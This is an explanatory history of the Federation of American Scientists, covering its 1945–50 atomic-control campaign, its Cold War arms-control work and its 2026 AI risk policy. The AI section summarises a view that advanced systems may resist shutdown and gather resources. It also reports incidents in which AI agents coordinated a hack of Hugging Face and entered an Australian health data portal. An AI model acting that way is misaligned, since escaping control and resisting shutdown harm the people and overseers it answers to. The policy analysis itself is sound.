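# The Federation of American Scientists: from the atomic scientists' campaign to AI policy

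## Who founded the Federation, and what did it win and lose between 1945 and 1950?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a science policy organisation in Washington that works on nuclear weapons, biological risks, artificial intelligence and other subjects where technical knowledge bears on government decisions. Scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded it in late 1945. They wanted a civilian agency to run atomic energy in the United States and an international authority to control its dangerous uses. Congress created the civilian agency in 1946, with large concessions to the military and to secrecy, but the international authority was never established.

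### The laboratories after Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that produced the bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The army ran it under General Leslie Groves and divided the work among several sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago studied reactors and plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, army rules kept scientists from discussing their work even with colleagues on the project. At Los Alamos, cleared scientists could talk to one another because the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on it.

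Some of the Chicago scientists worried about the politics of the bomb before anyone had used it. In June 1945 a group around the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which he later edited. The group advised against bombing Japanese cities and warned of a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. They thought the only real secret was that the bomb worked. Their advice had little effect, but the movement took its core beliefs from their reasoning.

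After Hiroshima, scientists at the main laboratories formed associations. The Chicago association dates from 26 September 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*. At first the scientists kept quiet in public because the War Department had asked them, in the physicist Leo Szilard's words, "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis that relies on the books of Alice Kimball Smith and Jessica Wang, traces the request to Groves.

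The members were mostly ordinary laboratory staff. Of the twenty-three delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, six were thirty-five or older, and most were around thirty. Willie Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist in his mid-thirties, led the delegates. About a thousand people organised across the country, according to the Federation's *President’s Message* for its seventieth anniversary. A few eminent scientists joined them, including Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon. But Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and James Conant stayed out. They already advised the government in private and trusted it more than their juniors did.

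Sources differ on when the associations became a federation. According to Drueding, delegates from every major laboratory were in Washington by 31 October 1945 to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. A blog entry, A Medley of Potpourri's *Federation of American Scientists* (2019), gives the date as 30 November, which fits badly with the Federation's part in setting up a public information committee that same month. A University of Chicago Library description, which SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016) reproduces, gives 1946. The two years probably refer to two bodies. The atomic scientists federated around the end of October 1945. They then merged with the Federation of American Scientists, a partner organisation open to all scientists and engineers, and the combined body used that name from early 1946.

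### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill for the control of atomic energy. Military lawyers had drafted it with help from Conant and Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. It proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. The commission would have custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information in the field, and authority over any research involving fission, on any scale. It could also declare information secret at the source. Anyone who passed on secrets with intent to endanger the country faced up to thirty years in prison.

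The bill did not give the army outright control of atomic energy, but it allowed military officers to hold the two full-time posts, and the scientists assumed that they would. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, reported that colleagues there expected an army man as administrator, a navy man as deputy, and part-time commissioners too busy elsewhere to restrain either. The scientists were more troubled that the bill had little on peaceful uses and no provision for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge thought a foreign scientist would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

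May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, with Groves, Bush and Conant among the witnesses in favour. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill, which many of the younger scientists took as an affront. Anderson guessed that "these worthy men were duped". Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had worked under the strict wartime rules, fought the bill hardest. The Los Alamos association held back for a while because Oppenheimer said that he was working to improve the bill and that open opposition would do harm.

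By mid-October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel, calling on members of Congress, writing to newspapers and asking supporters for letters and telegrams. The Chicago group enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists' allies included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, where Szilard and Anderson testified. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* described the House committee as "flooded with scientists' protests" and already overhauling the text.

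Truman's own staff helped defeat the bill. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave the president an analysis of its faults, and Truman withdrew his support. By December, opposition in the Senate was so strong that the bill did not come up for discussion.

### What the McMahon Act gave and what it took

The scientists' new champion was Brien McMahon of Connecticut. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes him as a first-term senator who saw atomic energy as a way to gain public attention. McMahon chaired a special Senate committee, took Condon as its adviser and let scientists teach its members some physics. On 20 December 1945 he introduced his own bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves objected that the bill's security provisions were weak and the military presence was too small.

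The bill made good progress for two months, until news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein argues that Groves leaked the story himself, and that it wrecked the campaign against secrecy. Congress was now receiving few letters in support of the bill. On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to look into everything the new commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won over General Eisenhower, then Chief of Staff. Hogness also worked with Vandenberg on a revised text that limited the board to military applications.

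The secrecy clauses changed more, and with less resistance. In April the section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", under which atomic information would be restricted unless the commission released it, rather than open unless the commission restricted it. The House added seventy-one amendments and passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Negotiators from the two chambers rejected the proposal for military men on the commission but kept the death penalty for betraying secrets. Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and the commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

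| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Part-time commission, full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers eligible for the top posts | No formal role | Military Liaison Committee; weapons production by the armed forces if the president approves |
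| Secrecy | Rules at the commission's discretion | No special category of secret | Restricted Data, secret until declassified |
| Heaviest penalty | Thirty years in prison | As in the existing Espionage Act | Death |

The law created an unusual category of secret called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, except what the government had explicitly declassified. Officials ordinarily make information secret by classifying individual documents, but Congress had made this whole field secret in advance, and the commission could only declassify parts of it. Wellerstein considers this "much worse than May-Johnson", a bill under which the commission would have classified documents much as the army and navy did.

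A case from Philadelphia showed how far the clause might reach. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war but never on the bomb. To show that secrecy was futile, they wrote a book on atomic weapons using published papers and the government's own technical history. One passage described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, which was still secret. Groves made them drop it. When the new commission inherited the file, its officials had to ask whether private citizens could commit a crime by thinking. The statute was vague enough to allow that reading, which lawyers and historians call "born secret". Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's later book, adds that officials soon stretched the label to cover matters that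 might embarrass the commission, including experiments in which researchers injected patients with plutonium without their consent.

The scientists accepted the clause. Wellerstein judges that their movement had lost momentum by the spring of 1946, and that they wanted any law that did not put the military in charge of everything. Drueding likewise writes that the Federation's leaders set their objections aside and pushed for passage. The physicist Wendell Furry, however, told The Harvard Crimson that the law gave only an appearance of civilian control, since the commission had to share all its information with a liaison board that owed it nothing in return. The clause on weapons partly supported his view. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president could order the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces. Truman left nearly all the bombs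 in civilian custody, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held almost the whole stockpile.

FAS, in its anniversary message, credits its founders with "successfully lobbying for civilian control", and historians accept the core of that claim. Wellerstein calls the scientists "a formidable lobby" and thinks McMahon's first draft looked like something they would have written. The museum quotes a legal scholar of 1948 who judged them "a major political factor" in the legislation. He was probably Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*. The American Institute of Physics' *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* include drafts of legislation, so Miller may have helped win the victory he described. Smith, whose *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is still the standard history, was also close to her subject. She had lived at Los Alamos and worked as assistant editor of the Bulletin, and Drueding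 often finds her uncritical.

The claim is also weaker because permanent Army control was never the likely alternative. The Department of Energy notes in its history of the project that policymakers expected at the end of the war to hand the bomb complex to "a largely civilian commission". The scientists can fairly claim to have stopped a bill that would have allowed military officers on the commission, and to have shaped the one that barred them. FAS's short version omits the secrecy rules that came with the second bill.

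### One world or none

Most of the scientists had always cared more about international control than civilian control. The National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's educational arm, summarised the argument for it in a leaflet as three points: no secret, no defence, world control. Soviet physicists could discover whatever American ones had, so secrecy would gain a little time but seriously harm American research. No defence could stop every bomber, and one bomb was enough to destroy a city. An arms race would therefore leave even the leading country unsafe. In a November 1945 statement that Inkstick reprints, the Oak Ridge scientists called for international control "with teeth in it" and above national sovereignty. Four of them later wrote to 154 public figures about world government.

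The Committee sold pamphlets, supplied speakers and lent its materials to churches, unions and women's groups. FAS's *Old Anti-nuclear Movie from FAS* describes it as a group of FAS members. Drueding describes it as an alliance with eleven civic organisations, which better explains how the scientists reached so many people.

Their best-known product was *One World or None*, a dollar paperback of essays that came out in March 1946 and sold nearly 100,000 copies. Einstein, Niels Bohr and Oppenheimer contributed. Philip Morrison, who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, described the same bomb falling on New York because he thought American readers would find a Japanese city remote. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrial country could build a bomb in about six years. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, took little more than half that time. The book was weaker on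 remedies. Szilard suggested that scientists might report their own governments' violations to an international agency, and the Federation's closing chapter told readers to discuss the book with friends and write to Congress. The commentator Elmer Davis found the contributors convincing on physics but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics".

A workable plan came from the State Department that same month. A board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written it for a committee under Dean Acheson, and Oppenheimer had supplied most of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium, inspect the plants that used it in quantity and permit peaceful work. No country could make weapons. The board also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding contaminants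 that would make it useless in bombs, but a panel that included Oppenheimer soon warned against relying on this to delay bomb-making by even a year. The Federation's members embraced the report anyway. Higinbotham later recalled that they "clasped the new bible" and went out to ring doorbells.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted punishments for violators settled in advance, with no Security Council veto to block them, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered in June 1946 that the United States should disarm at once and each state should then police itself. In September, a committee of scientists from both sides agreed that control was technically feasible, but Baruch told Truman the same month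 that he saw no agreement in sight. The talks reached formal deadlock in the spring of 1948.

Drueding lays much of the blame on Baruch, whose proposal took the Cold War for granted. Wellerstein doubts that any version could have worked, since real inspection would have forced Stalin to open up a closed society. He adds that later trouble with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes Baruch's insistence on penalties look shrewd. Wellerstein's argument is stronger, because Stalin was building a bomb in secret throughout the negotiations and milder wording is unlikely to have stopped him. The scientists' method was to teach voters, who would then press their representatives. This suited Congress but gave the scientists no influence over Moscow. They also had little influence over Baruch. Higinbotham wrote in his journal that Baruch's appointment left him "quite sick", but the Federation made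 no public comment.

### Money, loyalty and the end of the movement

In July 1946, while the House was debating the McMahon bill, Representative J. Parnell Thomas read into the record a report by the House Un-American Activities Committee on the Oak Ridge scientists. The committee charged, among other things, that the scientists favoured world government and corresponded with people abroad. The attack did not stop the bill, but it frightened Higinbotham, who began to look for Communists in his own organization. FBI files that Wang obtained record a meeting on 26 July between the Attorney General and people from the Federation. Their names are blacked out, but Wang believes they were Higinbotham and his colleague Joseph Rush. Two days later the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its director, Daniel Melcher, saying it wanted a better-known director. Thirteen of its fourteen staff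 resigned.

FAS tells this period more lightly. *The Early FAS and the FBI*, its own account, reports with some amusement that the FBI had investigated FAS and found no Communist domination, while the navy was sending a reluctant scientist to a local chapter as an informer. It does not mention Melcher's dismissal.

The Federation was also short of money. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, after spending about $23,000 in the first eight months of the year. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Einstein, had raised nearly $100,000 from its first appeal, but it could not fund a lobbying group without losing its tax exemption. The committee stopped raising money in June 1948 because its members no longer agreed on what to ask the public to support. Some wanted world government at once, others wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and Urey had begun to think about an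 alliance against totalitarian states.

Condon's case was the most public of the loyalty investigations. He directed the National Bureau of Standards, and in March 1948 Thomas, by then chairman of the Un-American Activities Committee, released a report calling him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The report relied on innuendo about his associates. The Federation, the American Physical Society and the Harvard physics department defended him, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July, but he remained under suspicion when he left government and later when he left industry. Scientists without his connections fared worse. J. W. Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which had been the law for more than three years.

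Smith attributed the decline to a loss of hope after the deadlock at the United Nations and to the government's growing use of scientists as advisers, which gave many of them another way to have a say. Wang, drawing on FBI files, adds fear as a cause. Fear cannot fully explain the decline, because the Federation was already in debt in the summer of 1946, well before most of the clearance cases, but it does help explain why so few people tried to revive the campaign. By 1948 some members were proposing that Federation officials label every public statement as either scientific fact or opinion, a distinction the founders had refused to make. The movement was effectively over by 1950, though the Federation and a few of its affiliates survived. The Washington Association of Scientists stayed active into 1957, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the Washington Association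 of Scientists Records 1946-1957* (2007).

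## How did a scientists' movement become a policy research organisation?

In the 1950s and 1960s volunteers ran FAS in their spare time. Daniel Singer, a lawyer who was its general counsel from 1960 to 1970, recalls in the Federation's *FAS in the 1960s* that about 2,000 members received a newsletter eight to ten times a year. For several years the volunteers put it together on his dining room table. They wrote about radiation hazards, passport denials, loyalty oaths and secrecy, and hoped that readers would take these matters up with the government. Their work got little attention outside FAS. The physicist Freeman Dyson, a former chairman, told the Federation in a *Q&A* (2011) that he once saw the FAS council endorse a pledge that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, but the vote took place during a record blizzard in New York and the next day's newspapers covered the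 storm instead.

The local associations declined too. In an encyclopedia entry on FAS, Adam Briggle counts about thirty chapters in the 1950s and two by 1970. FAS's annual budget in 1969 was roughly $7,000.

### One director and a newsletter

The fight over anti-ballistic missiles, interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads, revived FAS. In April 1970 Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering, became chairman. On 1 July Jeremy Stone, a 34-year-old mathematician who had written two books on arms control, became the first full-time director in about twenty years. Two former presidential science advisers, Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky, joined a new board of sponsors. Most of the eminent government advisers had kept away from the movement in 1945, but several of them now supported it publicly, and senators could not easily dismiss them as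 amateurs.

FAS told its members in the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1970) that it needed three or four thousand members, twice as many as it had, to pay for a Washington office. Its savings were running out. Stone disbanded the chapter system and, by Briggle's account, was the only employee for his first five years.

His first campaign, that summer, was against Safeguard, the Nixon administration's plan to defend missile silos. Stone summarised volumes of congressional testimony for about seventy senators. Barry Casper, a physicist who had volunteered for six weeks, helped get poster-sized charts to every Senate office, one or two a day. The main amendment, which would have stopped two additional sites, lost 52 to 47. FAS still counted the wider campaign a success, because the threat of defeat had made the administration shrink its plans and describe the system as a bargaining chip for talks with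 Moscow.

The outcome partly supports this. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences until the United States withdrew thirty years later. Stone had argued since the 1960s that each side would answer better defences with more missiles, and he went to Moscow five times late in that decade to make the case, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013). The historian Metta Spencer, quoted in Valley News's obituary of Stone, thinks the treaty came about "probably in part because of his freelance diplomacy". FAS can claim some credit for the pressure in Congress, but Stone was promoting the idea of the treaty before he worked there.

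In May 1971 FAS published a fifty-page study of Pentagon claims that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in military research. It concluded that officials had disclosed figures selectively and drawn alarming conclusions from them. According to the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1971), a Senate subcommittee then held its first public hearing in three years to hear from FAS. The Pentagon responded through the press the evening before the hearing, and Stone got up early to write a five-page rebuttal. The Christian Science Monitor called FAS a "public front for the opposition inside the Administration". The description was perceptive, because Stone had a staff of one and depended on people who had recently left government or still advised it.

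Stone stayed for thirty years. He led a delegation of scientists to China in 1972, campaigned for the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov and appeared on Nixon's enemies list. Working almost alone, he could take up whatever interested him, but he had few colleagues to check him. In his 1999 memoir he suggested, on flimsy evidence, that Philip Morrison had been a Soviet spy. Morrison, who had contributed to *One World or None* and won a seat on the FAS council the year Stone took over, rebutted the charge. The episode did lasting damage to Stone's reputation. Stone resigned in 2000.

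### Von Hippel and Velikhov

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, became chairman of FAS in 1979. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a space-based missile defence. In response, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to ask whether American scientists still opposed such defences. Stone and von Hippel replied that they did. That November they flew to Moscow with a group that included John Holdren, then vice chairman of FAS, as von Hippel recounted in Physics Today in 1989. The Americans hoped that their hosts had influence, but they learned only in 1985 that Velikhov did, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power with Velikhov among his advisers.

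Gorbachev's first step was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. Khrushchev had done the same in 1958, and another American group had proposed a moratorium to Moscow in January 1985, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The idea did not come from FAS. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. In October Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that private Western scientists might verify it. Von Hippel looked for volunteers, and the two men held a workshop in Moscow in May 1986.

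Of the groups that came, only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was free to act. Its physicist Thomas Cochran had already drawn up a plan for seismic stations around both countries' test sites. The NRDC raised $1 million, and its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

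That month von Hippel used an overhead projector to explain to Gorbachev how a small nuclear test could be detected even during an earthquake. Opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could wait for an earthquake and hide a test in its vibrations. But a distant earthquake shows up mainly at low frequencies, while an explosion also produces a signal at higher ones. Von Hippel showed a Norwegian recording from 1979 in which only an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the earthquake fades and a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres from the detectors, stands out clearly. Von Hippel called it a chemical explosion in 2013 and a nuclear test in his other accounts, but the point about frequencies holds either way.

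The Politburo disliked having foreigners near the test site, and Gorbachev wondered whether to call the project off. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." In August the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on all but the smallest tests. The Senate agreed six years later, and the United States has not tested since September 1992. The treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but is still not in force because nine required states, including the United States, have not ratified it. The monitoring was the collaboration's clearest success. Von Hippel brought the parties together, but the NRDC paid for the work and carried it out.

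In early 1987 Moscow was still refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited SDI, his missile defence programme. In February Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov, newly back from internal exile. Stone argued that the Soviets should ignore SDI and take the cuts, and Sakharov said that he was already planning to say so in public. The KGB had bugged the flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Von Hippel recalls in an interview (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019, *Citizen Scientist*) that someone, presumably Gorbachev, had underlined passages in it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. The argument therefore reached the Soviet leadership, but it is unclear whether it changed Gorbachev's mind, because Velikhov and other advisers were telling him the same thing. Gorbachev dropped the condition, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating 2,611 land-based missiles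 of intermediate and shorter range.

Von Hippel also told Sakharov of a proposal to cut each side to about 2,000 deployed warheads, roughly a tenth of what it had. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range warheads by only about half, and the two countries came down to around 2,000 much later.

In October 1987 von Hippel and three West European analysts wrote to Gorbachev, proposing that both sides cut their forces in Europe to an equal level, well below that of the weaker side. Gorbachev replied within about a month that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem". An American group that included von Hippel suggested withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe as a start, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced a withdrawal of 5,000. But von Hippel was not an expert on conventional forces, and the Europeans had done most of the thinking. Andrei Kokoshin,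 one of Velikhov's deputies, already favoured the policy. In 2013 von Hippel said Kokoshin had urged them to write the letter, but in 2019 he said only that Kokoshin might have given them the idea.

FAS and the Soviet committee also studied how to detect warheads. The Soviets wanted START to cover cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans objected that inspectors could not tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones. On 5 July 1989 Soviet physicists flew a neutron detector past the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and detected the plutonium in a warhead from as far as 70 metres. An NRDC team measured gamma rays from on top of the launch tube. The measurement took tens of minutes and revealed enough for American weapon designers to work out a plausible design for the warhead. The negotiators settled for a limit of 880 such missiles each, without verification. For the same study, Steve Fetter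 of the University of Maryland developed a way to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from trace elements in its graphite. An American government laboratory confirmed that the method works, but no treaty has used it.

In *FAS's Contribution to Ending the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race*, von Hippel credits FAS with "significant contributions" to ending the arms race. Most of the detailed testimony comes from him and his friends. The main outside support comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that networks of scientists and physicians changed Soviet policy. His publisher concedes that many observers consider the networks' influence negligible and give Reagan sole credit. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found Evangelista's case strong, though he claimed only that Gorbachev's positions were "at least in part" a product of such groups.

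Von Hippel's own account suggests that FAS had only a modest influence on Soviet policy. He knew that the Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for their proposals, and he suspected that they liked his title because it made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists. The reformers mostly wanted these policies already. FAS could give them technical arguments and a respectable foreign advocate because it had regular access to people near the Soviet leader, which its founders never had.

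### Counting warheads and publishing documents

From the mid-1980s FAS relied more on analysts and journalists than on famous scientists, and some of these analysts and journalists made publishing facts their method. Hans Kristensen directs its Nuclear Information Project, which estimates how many nuclear weapons each country has. Russia does not publish the size of its stockpile. The United States released historical totals in 2010, which let outsiders check their estimates of the American stockpile but not of other countries' stockpiles.

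FAS researchers start with official documents, testimony to legislatures and papers they obtain under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Scoville fellowship programme, which places young researchers there. They compare these with commercial satellite images. An image may show a new silo or fence, and the documents may show which weapon belongs there and how many warheads it can carry, but neither can show whether a warhead is inside. At Lakenheath, a British air base that American forces use, FAS has confirmed that builders are still working on a security perimeter. Its analysts treat this as a reason to ask whether American nuclear bombs have already arrived, but they do not say that they have.

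The estimates appear in the *Nuclear Notebook*, a column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Using its 2026 figures, von Hippel and colleagues write that the world's stockpile has "probably" grown by a few hundred warheads in three years because of China's expansion. Their wording shows that they are fairly confident the stockpile has grown but much less sure by how much. The method also depends on the satellite imagery companies are willing to show, and FAS has protested at Google's readiness to blur images when governments ask.

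Steven Aftergood ran the Project on Government Secrecy from 1991 to 2021. The Federation's leaders had accepted sweeping secrecy rules in 1946 in exchange for civilian control, but Aftergood worked to narrow official secrecy, mostly by publishing declassified and hard-to-find government documents. He also published a newsletter called *Secrecy News* and posted reports by the Congressional Research Service, which Congress did not release to the public itself until 2018.

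### From lobbying to policy memos

Stone's successors widened the agenda. Henry Kelly, who had worked at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, took over in 2000 and added projects such as a video game that teaches players about the immune system. Charles Ferguson, president from 2010 to 2017, set up expert task forces, including one on implementing the nuclear agreement with Iran.

The present chief executive, Daniel Correa, calls his approach "policy entrepreneurship". FAS pursues it mainly through the Day One Project, which began in 2019 to prepare ideas that a new administration could act on from its first day. An outside specialist, often an academic or a former official, proposes an idea, and staff help turn it into a short memo that describes the problem, names the agency that could act and sets out the steps. FAS then publishes the memo and takes it to officials and congressional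 staff. Stone wrote his own positions and argued for them in public, whereas the Day One staff mainly edit and promote other people's. This lets a small office cover far more subjects, but it also makes influence harder to establish. When an agency later does what a memo proposed, the memo's author may have persuaded it or may only have known what it was planning.

In his letter on 2025, Correa lists work on wildfires, extreme heat and the effects of AI on biological and nuclear risks. FAS also acquired MetroLab Network, a nonprofit that works on science policy with states and cities, and appointed its first chief science officer. Correa traces this approach to the founders, who he says championed Vannevar Bush's vision of a national science foundation. His account is selective, because Bush also helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which the founders came to Washington to defeat.

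### Members, money and independence

The membership figures are hard to reconcile. Judging by its own appeal, FAS had between 1,500 and 2,000 members in 1970. Briggle reports that membership had grown by 450 per cent by 1974, which would mean roughly 8,000 to 11,000 members. But von Hippel remembers only "a few thousand" in 1986, and Briggle gives just over 2,000 for the mid-2000s. Either most of the recruits soon left or the growth figure is wrong.

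By the 1990s FAS had a staff of about a dozen. Two-thirds of its $3 million budget in 2004 came from private foundations and one-third from government grants. Members' dues brought in $125,000, equal to about 4 per cent of the budget. Its income is also unsteady. In its tax filing for the year to June 2017, FAS reported revenue of $1.49 million, about half the 2004 budget. The MacArthur Foundation gave it about $10.6 million between 1984 and 2017.

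Grants allowed FAS to track nuclear arsenals and government secrecy for decades, which volunteers at a dining table could hardly have done. The founders' campaign had run into debt within a year. But FAS now answers mainly to funders, one of which has been the government it advises. Its legal position has also changed. In an appeal from the early 1970s, the Federation described itself as democratically structured and registered to lobby. Today it is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, and the law limits how much it may lobby.

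FAS has also lost most of its power to mobilise scientists. In 1970 it could still write to a thousand physics departments asking them to telegram their senators. A senator can ignore a memo without worrying about voters at home, even if it is better argued than a telegram.

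## What does the Federation say about AI, and what does it ask government to do?

FAS sets out its views on AI most fully in *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security published that May. The report came out of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and paid for the work. Yong-Bee Lim, FAS's associate director for global risk, led the project, and more than 300 people from government, universities, AI companies and think tanks attended its workshops. Between June 2025 and March 2026, FAS published six memos from the workshops, which it lists on its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) page. Two were about nuclear weapons, and the others covered military uses, biology, cyber attacks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often means AI as capable as people at intellectual work.

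FAS argues that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse. In *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026), it says AI changes the speed and scale of those dangers and how they interact. FAS is mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. The same system may help a hospital find flaws in its software and help a criminal exploit them.

### Three views of AI's future

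FAS sorts opinion about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks companies and investors have oversold a limited technology. Its members compare AI with cryptocurrencies and worry about fraud, wasted capital and officials buying systems that do not work. The "normal technology" camp takes its name from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its members expect AI to matter as electricity did, but to spread over decades while firms and agencies reorganise around it. They worry about people trusting unreliable systems and unskilled attackers gaining new abilities. The "autonomous power" camp thinks systems far more capable than people could arrive within years, perhaps because AI will take over the research that produces better AI. Such systems might gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help them reach whatever goal their makers gave them.

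FAS works mainly from the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views because it considers questions of global risk easiest to see from them. It keeps "mirage" as a warning against hype. This choice of subject does not refute the sceptics, who would expect much of the effort to be wasted. FAS replies that governments should favour measures that make sense under several views. That argument works well for testing, which would expose a useless product as readily as a dangerous one, but less well for limits on computer chips or on access to models, which have little point if AI is mostly hype.

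Events have since strengthened the case for FAS's choice. In May it wrote that current systems did not yet appear to have all the abilities needed to escape human control. By October Clara Langevin, who manages AI policy at FAS, thought such scenarios looked "considerably less hypothetical". In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) she cites two incidents. Hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Australia's public health system. Neither incident required superhuman intelligence, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems only appear to act on their own.

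### Risk as a product of three factors

FAS analyses these dangers with a formula familiar to American security agencies, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence (TVC). Threat covers the actors who might do harm, including their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. Splitting risk this way lets a government work on whichever factor is easiest to change. Vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the risk from polio by making people less vulnerable, although the virus still exists.

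An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone tries to shut down a power grid by hacking it, a 20 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, and $10 billion of damage if it does. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. Now suppose AI raises each factor by half, because more people can attempt the attack, the operators have installed AI tools they do not fully understand, and the failure spreads faster than engineers can respond. The expected loss becomes 0.15 × 0.30 × $15 billion, or $675 million a year. Three increases of 50 per cent have more than tripled the risk, which is why FAS worries about a technology that affects all three factors at once.

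Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, and often they are not. Attackers try more often when they know defences are weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in half of all years the chance of an attempt is 18 per cent and the chance of success is 36 per cent, and in the other half they are 2 and 4 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent, but the expected loss is now $328 million. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised the problem of correlated factors in a 2008 article on terrorism, which FAS cites. He also argued that a government cannot use scores from the formula to work out how best to divide its money among defences. Attackers adapt, so halving the grid's vulnerability would seem to save $100 million a year but would save less if they turned to hospitals instead.

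FAS accepts these limits and calls TVC a heuristic. It adds that analysts cannot estimate threat and vulnerability separately when an AI system escapes its operators' control, because poor oversight is both the vulnerability and what made the system a threat. The formula is therefore least reliable for the "autonomous power" scenarios, the worst FAS considers. FAS mostly uses it as a checklist to ask which factor a given policy would reduce, a use that doesn't require numbers.

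### Government capacity and five pillars

FAS first recommends strengthening the government's own expertise. It wants agencies to hire more technical staff, and it wants a reserve corps of AI experts the government could call on in a crisis. It also wants trusted channels for companies to share sensitive information with officials, and it praises Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear safeguards in AI models as an example. FAS argues that its other measures, which it groups into five "pillars", will fail if officials cannot check what companies tell them.

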